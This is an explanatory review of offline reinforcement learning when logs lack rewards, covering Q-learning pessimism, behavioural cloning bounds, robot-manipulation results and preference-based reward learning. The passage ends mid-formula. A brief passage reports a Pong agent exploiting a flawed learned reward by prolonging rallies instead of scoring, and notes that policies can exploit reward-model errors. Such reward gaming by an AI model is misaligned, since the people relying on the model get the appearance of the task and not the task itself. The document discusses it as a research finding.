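# Learning Rewards from Human Preferences When Offline Data Has No Reward Signal

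## Why learning from logged data needs a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, such as steering a robot or choosing a patient's successive treatments. Usually, a program acts, observes the result, receives a number called the reward that scores it, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect higher rewards over time. In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, usually somebody else's, without acting itself. It has to produce the best rule for acting that it can before anyone uses that rule.

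The motive for learning from logged data is practical. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, that collecting new experience is expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or medicine. No hospital would let a half-trained program treat patients, but hospitals already have years of treatment histories that include physicians' decisions. Standard algorithms need a reward for every row of data, and many datasets have none. Researchers have proposed several ways to supply the missing rewards or learn without them, but disagree about which works best.

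### What a log holds

For example, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for comparing offline algorithms, includes a log of a ball rolling through a two-dimensional maze. To generate the log, a script picks a location at random, a planner lays out waypoints leading to it, and a simple controller pushes the ball from one waypoint to the next. When the ball arrives, the script picks another location.

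At each time step, the log records a state and an action. The state is the situation at that moment, here four numbers giving the ball's position and velocity along two axes. The action here is the acceleration applied along each axis, as *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) describes. A state, an action and the next state make up one transition, and a run of consecutive transitions is a trajectory. The logs are large for so small a problem. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) counts 999,869 transitions for the smallest maze in the set and 3,999,692 for the largest.

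A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, in each state. The waypoint controller is roughly a policy, but it also stores which waypoint comes next. The log can therefore contain quite different pushes for the same position and velocity, depending on which waypoint the ball was heading for.

To rank policies, reinforcement learning adds up rewards. The return of a trajectory is

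$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which decisions matter. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, set it at $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps in this example.

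The maze log that Fu and colleagues distribute includes a reward based on the ball's distance from one fixed goal. Without that column, a learner can still infer from the remaining ones how the ball responds to a push and where the walls are, but not which places were worth reaching.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that the same log without rewards can be used to teach different behaviors. Their log held trips of a simulated robot between random points on a small grid, with no complete lap of the maze. By adding human judgments of which stretches of movement were better, they trained one policy to circle the maze counter-clockwise and another to circle it clockwise. They also trained policies to trace a Z and a digital 2.

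### The reward term in Q-learning

Most of the offline algorithms in this field descend from Q-learning. It estimates a quantity $Q(s,a)$, the return a learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. For each logged transition from $s$ to $s'$ the algorithm revises its estimate, in the form that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, give:

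$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much each update changes the estimate. The new information in the brackets is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

When the update is repeated over the whole log, a reward at the goal first raises the value of the last push before it, then the push before that, and so on. Value also spreads from one trajectory to another, so if one logged trip runs from A to B and another from B to C, the algorithm can find the route from A to C even though nobody travelled it. Fu and colleagues call this stitching. It is a major reason to use rewards, since nothing in copying whole trips would lead a program to join them.

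Consider where each term comes from. The log supplies $s$, $a$ and $s'$. An engineer chooses $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The value of the next state is the algorithm's own earlier estimate. That leaves $r$ as the only place where information about the task can get in. Suppose $r$ is zero on every row and the estimates start at zero. They never move, and every action ties with every other. A positive constant $c$ is no better: in a task without an end, every logged action drifts towards the same value, $c/(1-\gamma)$. Now let $r$ be $+1$ for each step that takes the ball clockwise and $-1$ for each step the other way. The algorithm will look for a clockwise lap, and swapping the two signs will send it round in the opposite direction with no other change to the data. (Practical offline algorithms also lean on the logged behaviour itself, which is why some of them do well on some datasets even with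 a constant reward.)

### Actions the log does not contain

The problem is still hard once the reward column is filled in. Positions and velocities are continuous, so a table cannot hold a value for each, and current methods instead fit a neural network to the quantity in the brackets. The maximum in the update runs over every possible action $a'$, including actions nobody took in that state. The network estimates values for those actions too, but the data contain nothing to correct those estimates when they are wrong.

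These errors can be too high or too low, but the maximum picks the action with the highest estimate, so it favors overestimates. The next update then copies the inflated value into the estimate for the preceding state. A learner that can act corrects this mistake when it tries the overrated action, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. A learner with a fixed log can't try the action, so it never gets that correction. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, and the log contains answers only for what people or controllers did.

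Fujimoto and colleagues named the problem extrapolation error and measured it on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In one experiment, they trained two copies of the same algorithm simultaneously on the same stream of data, but only one copy controlled the robot. The other copy ended up performing much worse in every trial. In another experiment, they gave the algorithm a million transitions from a trained expert. It soon favoured actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Levine and colleagues reproduce results in which the return rises early in training and then collapses. Enlarging the dataset generally did not prevent the collapse.

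The usual remedy is pessimism, which means assigning low value to actions with little data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, explain it with a choice among several actions and no states to track. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 1/4. Suppose there are eleven actions and 1,000 rows of data, with 990 rows for the good action and one for each of the ten bad ones. The chance that at least one bad action gives a reward of 1 on its single try is about 94%. That action then has an average of 1 in the data, so a learner that chooses the highest average reward picks a bad action.

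Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty from each average before comparing them:

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of rows showing action $a$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\delta$ is a small allowed chance of error. With $\delta$ at 1/1,000, the penalty lowers the good action's score by about 0.07, to 0.43, and the lucky action's score by about 2.24, to $-1.24$. For tasks with many steps, Kumar, Hong and colleagues analyse the same idea with a different penalty. They subtract it from the reward inside the update, so an action with little data appears to have earned a low reward.

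Three algorithms turn up repeatedly in the experiments on missing rewards, and each has its own way of staying near the data.

- Advantage-weighted regression, from Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, imitates the logged actions but gives more weight to those that did better than average for their state.
- Conservative Q-learning, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learns deliberately low value estimates, pushing down the values of actions the policy favours relative to those in the log.
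- Implicit Q-learning, from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluates an action outside the log, and estimates from the logged actions alone how well the better ones do.

### Coverage

Pessimism keeps a learner close to what the log contains, so its success depends on whether the log contains good behaviour. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this with a number written $C^*$. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time, discounted in the same way as the return, that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share that the same pair has in the data. Then

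$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

$C^*$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the best policy's share of visits to the data's share. If the best policy spends 2% of its time pushing left in a certain corridor and that move makes up 0.5% of the log, the ratio there is 4, so $C^*$ is at least 4. If the best policy depends on a move that never appears in the log, $C^*$ is infinite. Because both sets of shares add up to one, $C^*$ can't be lower than 1, and it equals 1 only when the two sets match exactly, which means that the best policy itself produced the data.

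This requirement is fairly modest because it doesn't call for data on states the best policy would never enter, whereas much earlier theory required data on whatever any policy might do. Once $C^*$ is clearly above 1, the error bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove for their pessimistic method scales roughly as $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for $N$ rows, with the number of states and the horizon held fixed. If $C^*$ is four times as large, the same guarantee therefore takes four times as much data. Pessimism can still be necessary when coverage is good. In the example with eleven actions, $C^*$ is about 1.01, and the learner that relied on averages still chose badly.

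The best policy depends on the reward, so $C^*$ depends on both the log and the task. For example, a log of clockwise laps perfectly covers the task of circling clockwise but hardly covers circling counterclockwise. If a log has no rewards, we can't judge its coverage until we specify the task.

### Why the rewards are missing

Logged data often comes from activities unrelated to the task an engineer later has in mind. Fu and colleagues mention click records and video from cars, which companies collect incidentally and which may not be directed at that task. According to *RENEW* (2026), robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare all have large bodies of interaction data for which reward annotation is expensive or unavailable. Even when a log includes rewards, they may not fit a new task. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that learns to make soup with onions and carrots from its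 records of making onion-and-meat soup and carrot-and-cucumber soup. The robot can reuse the movements, but its recorded rewards were for the old recipes.

In other cases people know only the final outcome. Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, give the example of the strategy game StarCraft, where feedback usually concerns the result of a whole match, not the contribution of each command. An engineer can enter that result as the reward on the last step, with zeros everywhere else, but the algorithm then has to infer which of a long series of commands mattered. Fu and colleagues count such sparse rewards among the features that make a dataset hard to learn from.

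Some goals are hard to write as a formula. Anyone can see whether a ball has traced a Z, but it takes some thought to score how much the ball's position and velocity at each instant contribute to the Z, and a careless formula may reward something else. Shin and colleagues also tried a maze in which the supervisor wanted the robot to reach a goal without crossing a region in the middle. A reward based on distance to the goal doesn't account for that region.

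### Ways of supplying what is missing

The most direct fix is for an engineer to write the reward by hand. This takes a line of code when the goal is a location on a map, but it gets harder as the number of requirements grows.

People can also attach numerical scores to parts of the log. They can't score millions of rows, so they have to choose which ones to score. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies how to select states for reward labeling when only a limited number can be labeled, and how the selection affects the resulting policy. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses the same set-up, including the individual labels, but fits a model to them to estimate rewards for the rest of the log.

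Learning from demonstrations does not need a reward. A person or a controller performs the task, and behavioural cloning trains a policy on the recordings, using supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state.

The remaining fix is to have annotators watch two short segments from the log and say which is better, or that they are equal. With enough of these answers, a program can fit a reward function, using the Bradley–Terry model as its assumption about how preferences follow from rewards. It can then write the function's outputs into the empty reward column, and any of the algorithms above can run as usual. Other methods skip the reward function and train the policy on the comparisons directly.

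Zhang and Kashima argue that comparisons require only a basic understanding of the task and take less time than demonstrations. Shin and colleagues argue that people find comparisons much easier to give than fine-grained scores or near-optimal demonstrations. Even if they are right, comparisons may not be the best choice, because an easy answer may carry little information, while a single good demonstration contains a correct action for every step. A fair evaluation of these methods has to consider how much time and money each requires, how skilled the people supplying the data must be, and how good the resulting policy is.

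## The case for copying expert demonstrations

Behavioural cloning treats learning a task as predicting what a demonstrator did in each state. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the most common version, which picks the policy with the smallest total

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}$$

The data are $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, and $\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)$ is the probability the policy gives to the demonstrator's action at step $h$ of demonstration $i$. Each term of the loss, $-\log \pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)$, is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 4.6 if it was 1%, so the loss is high when the policy all but rules out something the demonstrator did. Developers train language models on the same loss, with the next word as the action, and typically train large robot policies on it too. According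 to *RL²-VLA* (2026), vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, learn by maximising the log-probability of short runs of demonstrated actions.

Copying demonstrations is attractive largely because the formula needs no reward, estimate of future value, or pessimism penalty. Nobody has to write a reward or fill in missing ones in the dataset, and no engineer has to guess how strong the penalty should be. Without a value estimate, there is also no maximum over actions nobody took, which is where the runaway overestimates of offline Q-learning begin. Foster and colleagues add that people can often easily show a task when they would struggle to write a reward for it, and that training tends to be much more stable than in reinforcement learning. A demonstration also conveys requirements that nobody thought to state. For example, someone who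 steers the maze robot around a forbidden region shows that it should avoid that region, without having to write the rule as a formula.

However, cloning needs demonstrations of the task itself. A policy cloned from the maze log, which records trips to random places, would wander. Plain cloning also can't distinguish a demonstrator's good actions from bad ones, so its objective is to match the demonstrator rather than do better.

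### How small errors grow

The classical objection comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Supervised learning assumes that a program will face the same kind of data it trained on. A policy breaks that assumption because its actions determine which states it reaches next. *π\*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's account of one of its models, describes how this happens on a real robot. The gripper lands slightly off or knocks something over, and the scene no longer looks quite like any demonstration. Another mistake is then more likely, and it is likely to be bigger.

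Suppose each step of an $H$-step task is worth at most 1 point, and the imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each state the expert would visit. The first mistake comes at any given step with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and in the worst case it loses the reward from every remaining step, of which there are at most $H$. Over $H$ steps, the expected loss is therefore up to $\varepsilon H^2$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as $\min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}$, up to a constant, and attributes the squared term to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake. With one error in a thousand steps, a 100-step task could lose 10 of its 100 points, and a 1,000-step task could lose all of its points. If each mistake affected only its own step, the losses would be 0.1 points and 1 point.

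Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes while gradually shifting control from the expert to the learned policy. A later and better-known method, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. Both methods collect new data in the states the learner visits, which is impossible when training only on a fixed log.

### The reply from log-loss cloning

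Foster and colleagues argue that much of the problem comes from how earlier theory measured error, which was to count mismatched actions one step at a time. They instead consider whether the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a trajectory. Until the first departure, the two have visited the same states, so the chance of at least one departure is the same whichever of them is in control. Switching from the expert's states to the imitator's therefore adds no error, and the expected loss is at most that chance multiplied by $R$, the largest total reward a trajectory can earn.

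The logarithm does the rest. Adding up log-probabilities over the steps gives the log-probability of the whole sequence of choices, so minimising the loss fits whole trajectories at once. Standard statistics then bounds the trajectory-level error by a quantity that shrinks as $1/n$ and has no $H$ in it. For a deterministic expert $\pi^*$, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

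where $J$ is the expected return, $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies the program chooses among. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, $\delta = 0.05$ and a total reward of at most 1, the shortfall is at most 0.14. That holds for a task of 100 steps and for one of 10,000.

That figure depends on several conditions. The expert must be among the candidates. If even the best candidate sometimes picks the wrong action, the guarantee for mismatch-counting cloning again has an error term that grows with $H$. Log-loss cloning avoids this under a stricter measure of how well the candidates fit. The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as when one neural network is used throughout. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$. The total reward must also stay bounded as the task gets longer. If every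 step can earn up to 1, then $R = H$ and the loss grows linearly, which is still a factor of $H$ better than the classical bound.

Copying can also take more demonstrations when the expert acts randomly. The general error bound then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as $H^2$. This matters with human experts because they seldom do a task the same way twice.

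Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, querying the expert during training cannot improve on these rates. They still expect such queries to help in practice, for reasons unrelated to the horizon. For instance, an expert's opening moves may be very hard to copy, while correcting a bad opening is simple.

In their experiments, the researchers cloned neural-network experts using imitators of the same design, so the expert was guaranteed to be among the candidates. They also scaled the rewards so that the expert's total reward would not grow with task length. For a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's shortfall did not increase significantly with task length. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complicated expert.

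The argument has a gap for robots. Their actions are often real numbers, such as accelerations, which an imitator can approximate but, unlike a chess move, almost surely cannot match exactly. The imitator then departs from the expert at the first step, and the trajectory-level bound becomes useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting error can be far worse than quadratic, even when disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. For some such systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in use that exceed its training error by a factor exponential in $H$. The proof pairs two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose corrections stabilise its own system but not the other, so any policy the learner chooses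 destabilises one of the two.

The result applies to every method that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning, so it is not an argument for rewards. The remedies change the form of the policy or broaden the data. Two such policies are action chunking, which commits to several actions at a time, and the diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise step by step from a random starting point. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help, even with plain cloning. In the simulations of Simchowitz and colleagues, cloning with a squared-error loss drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and chunks of four or eight actions improved the diffusion policy further. Applying no control eventually beat every learned policy, which suggests how contrived the worst case is. The walker of Foster and colleagues also had continuous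 actions but showed no such blow-up in error.

### Skilled and mixed demonstrators

For several years the main evidence from human data came from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). People operated robot arms remotely on five simulated tasks and three real ones. Most of the simulated tasks had two human datasets: 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, and 300 from six operators, of whom two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. For the two easiest tasks, the researchers also recorded data from a reinforcement-learning program at successive stages of its training.

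They compared plain cloning, cloning with a recurrent network that retains information from recent observations, and several other methods. These included conservative Q-learning and batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues designed to counter extrapolation error. The reinforcement-learning methods received a true reward for completing the task, so a missing reward cannot explain their results. The table gives percentage success rates for three of the simulated tasks.

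| Task and source of data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | Batch-constrained Q-learning | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can, machine-made | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Move a can, one skilled operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Move a can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Nut onto rod, one skilled operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Nut onto rod, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
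| Two-arm hammer transfer, one skilled operator | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Two-arm hammer transfer, six operators | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

Batch-constrained Q-learning outperformed both kinds of behavioral cloning on the machine-generated datasets but fell behind on nearly all the human ones. Memory made a large difference on the hardest task in the table. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest this is because people act on what they have just done as well as what they currently see.

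Plain cloning outperformed two methods that use rewards even on mixed data, where rewards should have helped by distinguishing good attempts from clumsy ones. In a direct test, one operator recorded two trials from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can correctly and one tossing it out of the bin. Cloning had no information about which half to copy, but it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 44.7% for batch-constrained Q-learning and 6% for conservative Q-learning. IRIS, which combines memory with value estimates, did best at 75.3%, so the rewards were of some use.

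These results cover algorithms from 2018 to 2020 and don't include implicit Q-learning. Kumar, Hong and colleagues later identified conditions under which offline reinforcement learning should outperform cloning even on expert data. The comparison also overstates every method's performance, because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy in the simulator throughout training and reported its best score. Cloning may have no pessimism to tune, but it still requires deciding when to stop training. When they chose a cloned policy by its prediction loss on held-out data, or took the last one, performance fell by between 10% and 100%.

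### Repairs for imperfect demonstrations

The simplest repair is to throw away the bad trajectories. In the same study, this helped plain cloning but hurt cloning with memory. On the nut task, plain cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time when trained on only the 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, and 52.7% when trained on all 300. Cloning with memory succeeded 66% of the time with those 100 and 78% with all 300. Filtering requires a return, a success label or a person's judgment of who is good at the task, and it must leave enough good trajectories to train on.

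A gentler approach keeps all the demonstrations and multiplies each term of the cloning loss by a confidence weight, so that doubtful demonstrations count for less. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) notes that one such method, from Wu and colleagues in 2019, assumes labels for how close to optimal the demonstrations are, so experts still have to grade the demonstrations even if they no longer provide them.

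DemoDICE, from Kim and colleagues, does without grades. It takes a set of expert demonstrations and a supplementary log of unknown quality. In the form that *CEIL* (2023) gives, it looks for the policy that maximises

$$-D_{KL}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{E}) - \alpha\, D_{KL}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\beta})$$

Here $d^{\pi}$, $d^{E}$ and $d^{\beta}$ are the relative frequencies of each state-action pair under the policy, under the expert and in the larger supplementary log, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term draws the policy towards the expert, while the second keeps it near the supplementary log, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term.

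*Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) divides the algorithm into three stages. First, a classifier learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the rest, and its output serves as a substitute reward that is high for expert-like behaviour. A second network then estimates long-run value from that reward. Finally, the policy learns by cloning, weighted by the value estimates. The policy can therefore learn from the parts of an unskilled operator's trajectory that lead towards situations the expert would be in.

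By this stage, much of cloning's simplicity has gone, because there is a reward, a value network and a coefficient to tune. Staying near the log is also a poor idea if most of the log is bad, so the relaxed-matching paper proposes a looser constraint. DemoDICE still needs some demonstrations known to be expert. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) points out that DemoDICE needs the expert's actions as well, so a video of somebody doing the task is not enough.

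Inverse reinforcement learning infers the demonstrator's reward, usually by running a policy in the environment to test each guess. IQ-Learn (Garg et al., 2021) can instead work from a fixed log by fitting a single $Q$ function under which the demonstrated actions are likely. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $Q(s,a)$ then gives the reward the demonstrator appears to have been pursuing.

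### How far large cloned policies go

Robotics relies on cloning more than any other field of control. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, says these models are generally trained by imitation and found that most attempts to add reinforcement learning were still confined to simulation or simplified set-ups. Physical Intelligence, which builds some of the largest of these policies, says it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time with demonstrations alone, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time.

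*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the same model, added a reward to deal with this. After each trial, a person judges whether it succeeded. Each step gets a reward of −1 and a failed trial gets a large extra penalty, so a fast success has the highest return. A second network learns to predict the return from each moment, and the system marks an action "positive" if it turned out sufficiently better than predicted. The policy then clones all the data, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input. In use, the operators set the mark to positive.

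Training on the robot's own trials more than doubled its successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures. On a laundry test that counted a shirt as folded only if the collar faced up, two rounds of 600 trials brought the success rate to 97%. A policy trained on the same data with advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. Amin and colleagues think this kind of weighting effectively discards too much of the data.

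The system still needed a reward even with human corrections. Operators could take over when the robot was about to fail, and the system always marked their actions as positive. But taking over disrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) similarly argues that picking up a screwdriver may be easy, but quickly lining it up with a tiny screw is hard to learn from demonstrations alone. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) uses reinforcement learning because it considers imitation limited by the quality of the demonstrations.

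The biggest gains in π\*0.6 came from new trials on real robots, which someone with only a log cannot run. The evidence for rewards at the offline stage is more modest. Amin and colleagues found that pre-training with the good-or-bad marks, then fine-tuning on demonstrations, outperformed the standard recipe without the marks.

The company's next model gives cloning only qualified support, because some of the behaviour it copied had been learned from rewards. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained a policy of about five billion parameters to maximise an approximate log-probability of recorded actions. Without any task-specific training, it matched specialist models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning at jobs such as operating an espresso machine. However, its data included trials by policies that reinforcement learning had already improved.

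The data also included failures, and people had scored each episode's quality from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches containing mistakes. Ai and colleagues included these judgments and the episode's length in the policy's instructions, then at run time asked for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. They warn that naive training on such a mixture would blend the strategies into a mediocre average. Cloning on this scale no longer requires every demonstrator to be an expert, but somebody still has to judge which behaviour is better. Comparisons can also provide these judgments. *ALIGN* (2026) describes a robot system, χ0, that predicts the relative advantage within a pair and converts it into a good-or-bad label for a cloned policy.

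## The case for learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise when something is done well even if they couldn't do it themselves. Zhang and Kashima give the example of a sports fan, who can appreciate a professional's moves without being able to make them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) consider robots with many joints and very unhuman bodies, which a person would struggle to steer through a task. There may be no expert to copy in such cases, but a person can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. The two-stage method fits a reward function to such choices, then uses it to train a policy.

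The main appeal of learning a reward from comparisons is that annotators only have to convey what they want. The log already records how the robot responds to its actions, and the offline algorithm can join pieces of different trajectories. A few dozen answers may therefore be enough to reuse a million rows of old data for a new purpose, and the policy can learn behavior that no trajectory in the log contains.

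### From live training to fixed logs

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons while the program was still learning. Software picked pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the recent behaviour of a simulated robot or game-playing program. Contractors chose the better clip of each pair, typically in three to five seconds. A neural network learned a reward function from their choices while the policy trained on the rewards that network currently produced. In eight simulated robot tasks, programs trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched programs trained on the true reward. It's unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip, but the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips by answering 900 queries themselves in less than an hour.

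One test in the same paper is a warning for anyone with a fixed log. The researchers gathered all the comparisons from a scripted annotator at the start of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally have to keep giving feedback as the program learns.

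An offline method can't follow that advice, but the problem seen in Pong should be smaller. In Pong, the policy moved on to situations unlike those in the early clips, and the reward network's predictions there were unreliable. With a fixed log, the clips and the policy's training data come from the same record, and pessimism discourages the policy from straying far from it. A policy can still exploit errors in the learned reward.

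Two groups applied the method to offline data in 2021. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, observed that annotators can compare segments of robot behavior already recorded in logs, so nobody has to build an accurate simulator or run a half-trained robot to produce them. Zhang and Kashima focused on crowds of untrained annotators. They drew 50,000 clips of 30 steps each from logs of each of four Atari games, and used 2,500 simulated annotators with varying error rates. The basic method has changed little since then, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes it as the standard setting.

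### The procedure

In the fuller version that Shin and colleagues published in 2023, the procedure runs as follows.

1. A program cuts the logged trajectories into short segments and pairs them up.
2. An annotator compares the two segments of each pair. The program can choose pairs at random or look for the most informative ones.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the answers. Its input is a state, or a state and an action, and its output is a single number.
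4. The program applies the reward model to every transition in the log, including the great majority that no annotator has seen, and writes the results into the reward column.
5. An offline algorithm, such as advantage-weighted regression or implicit Q-learning, trains a policy on the completed log.

Shin and colleagues alternate between asking annotators to compare pairs and fitting the reward model to their answers. In the maze tasks, they begin with five random pairs, then add one pair at a time and update the model after each answer. Annotators aren't needed to relabel the log or train a policy on it, so an engineer can try several offline algorithms on the same relabelled log without collecting more comparisons.

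Christiano and colleagues found that comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips, and that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. People spent most of their time on very short clips just understanding what was happening, while for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which that proportionality held.

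### The Bradley–Terry model

An annotator's answer concerns a whole segment, but the algorithm needs a reward for each step. The usual bridge is to assume that a segment's appeal is the sum of its step rewards. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward model's output and $R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the total it predicts for segment $\sigma$. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that an annotator prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$ as

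$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^0)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^0))}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. It is one half when they are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one will beat the other.

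To fit the model, a program adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

$$L = -\sum \Big[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) + (1-y)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) \Big]$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the annotator preferred $\sigma^1$, 0 if they preferred $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the model currently predicts totals of 1.2 for $\sigma^1$ and 0.4 for $\sigma^0$. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers $\sigma^1$ is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 0.69. If the annotator prefers $\sigma^1$, the label is 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. The size of the gradient for each total is the gap between the label and the prediction, $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$, and the update pushes the total for $\sigma^1$ up and the total for $\sigma^0$ down with that strength. If the annotator instead prefers $\sigma^0$, the loss is 1.17 and the push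 is 0.69 in the opposite direction. A tie, labeled 0.5, gives a push of 0.19 that brings the totals closer together. As the predicted probability of the annotator's choice approaches 1, the push approaches zero.

Because the total is a plain sum, every step in the preferred segment gets the same upward push on its reward, whether or not it influenced the annotator's choice. The model can correct for this only over many comparisons. Suppose the annotator wants clockwise laps, but the ball in the preferred segment spends half its time resting in a corner. This comparison also pushes up the reward for resting there. But resting in a corner will also appear in rejected segments, which push its reward back down. Clockwise movement appears mostly in preferred segments, so its reward keeps rising. With few labels, the pushes on irrelevant steps may not fully cancel.

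Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that labels on whole trajectories are enough in principle. They analyse a pessimistic algorithm that fits a step-by-step reward and a value estimate together. When each label is a numerical score for the whole trajectory, the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return after roughly

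$$n \approx \frac{H^4\, C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

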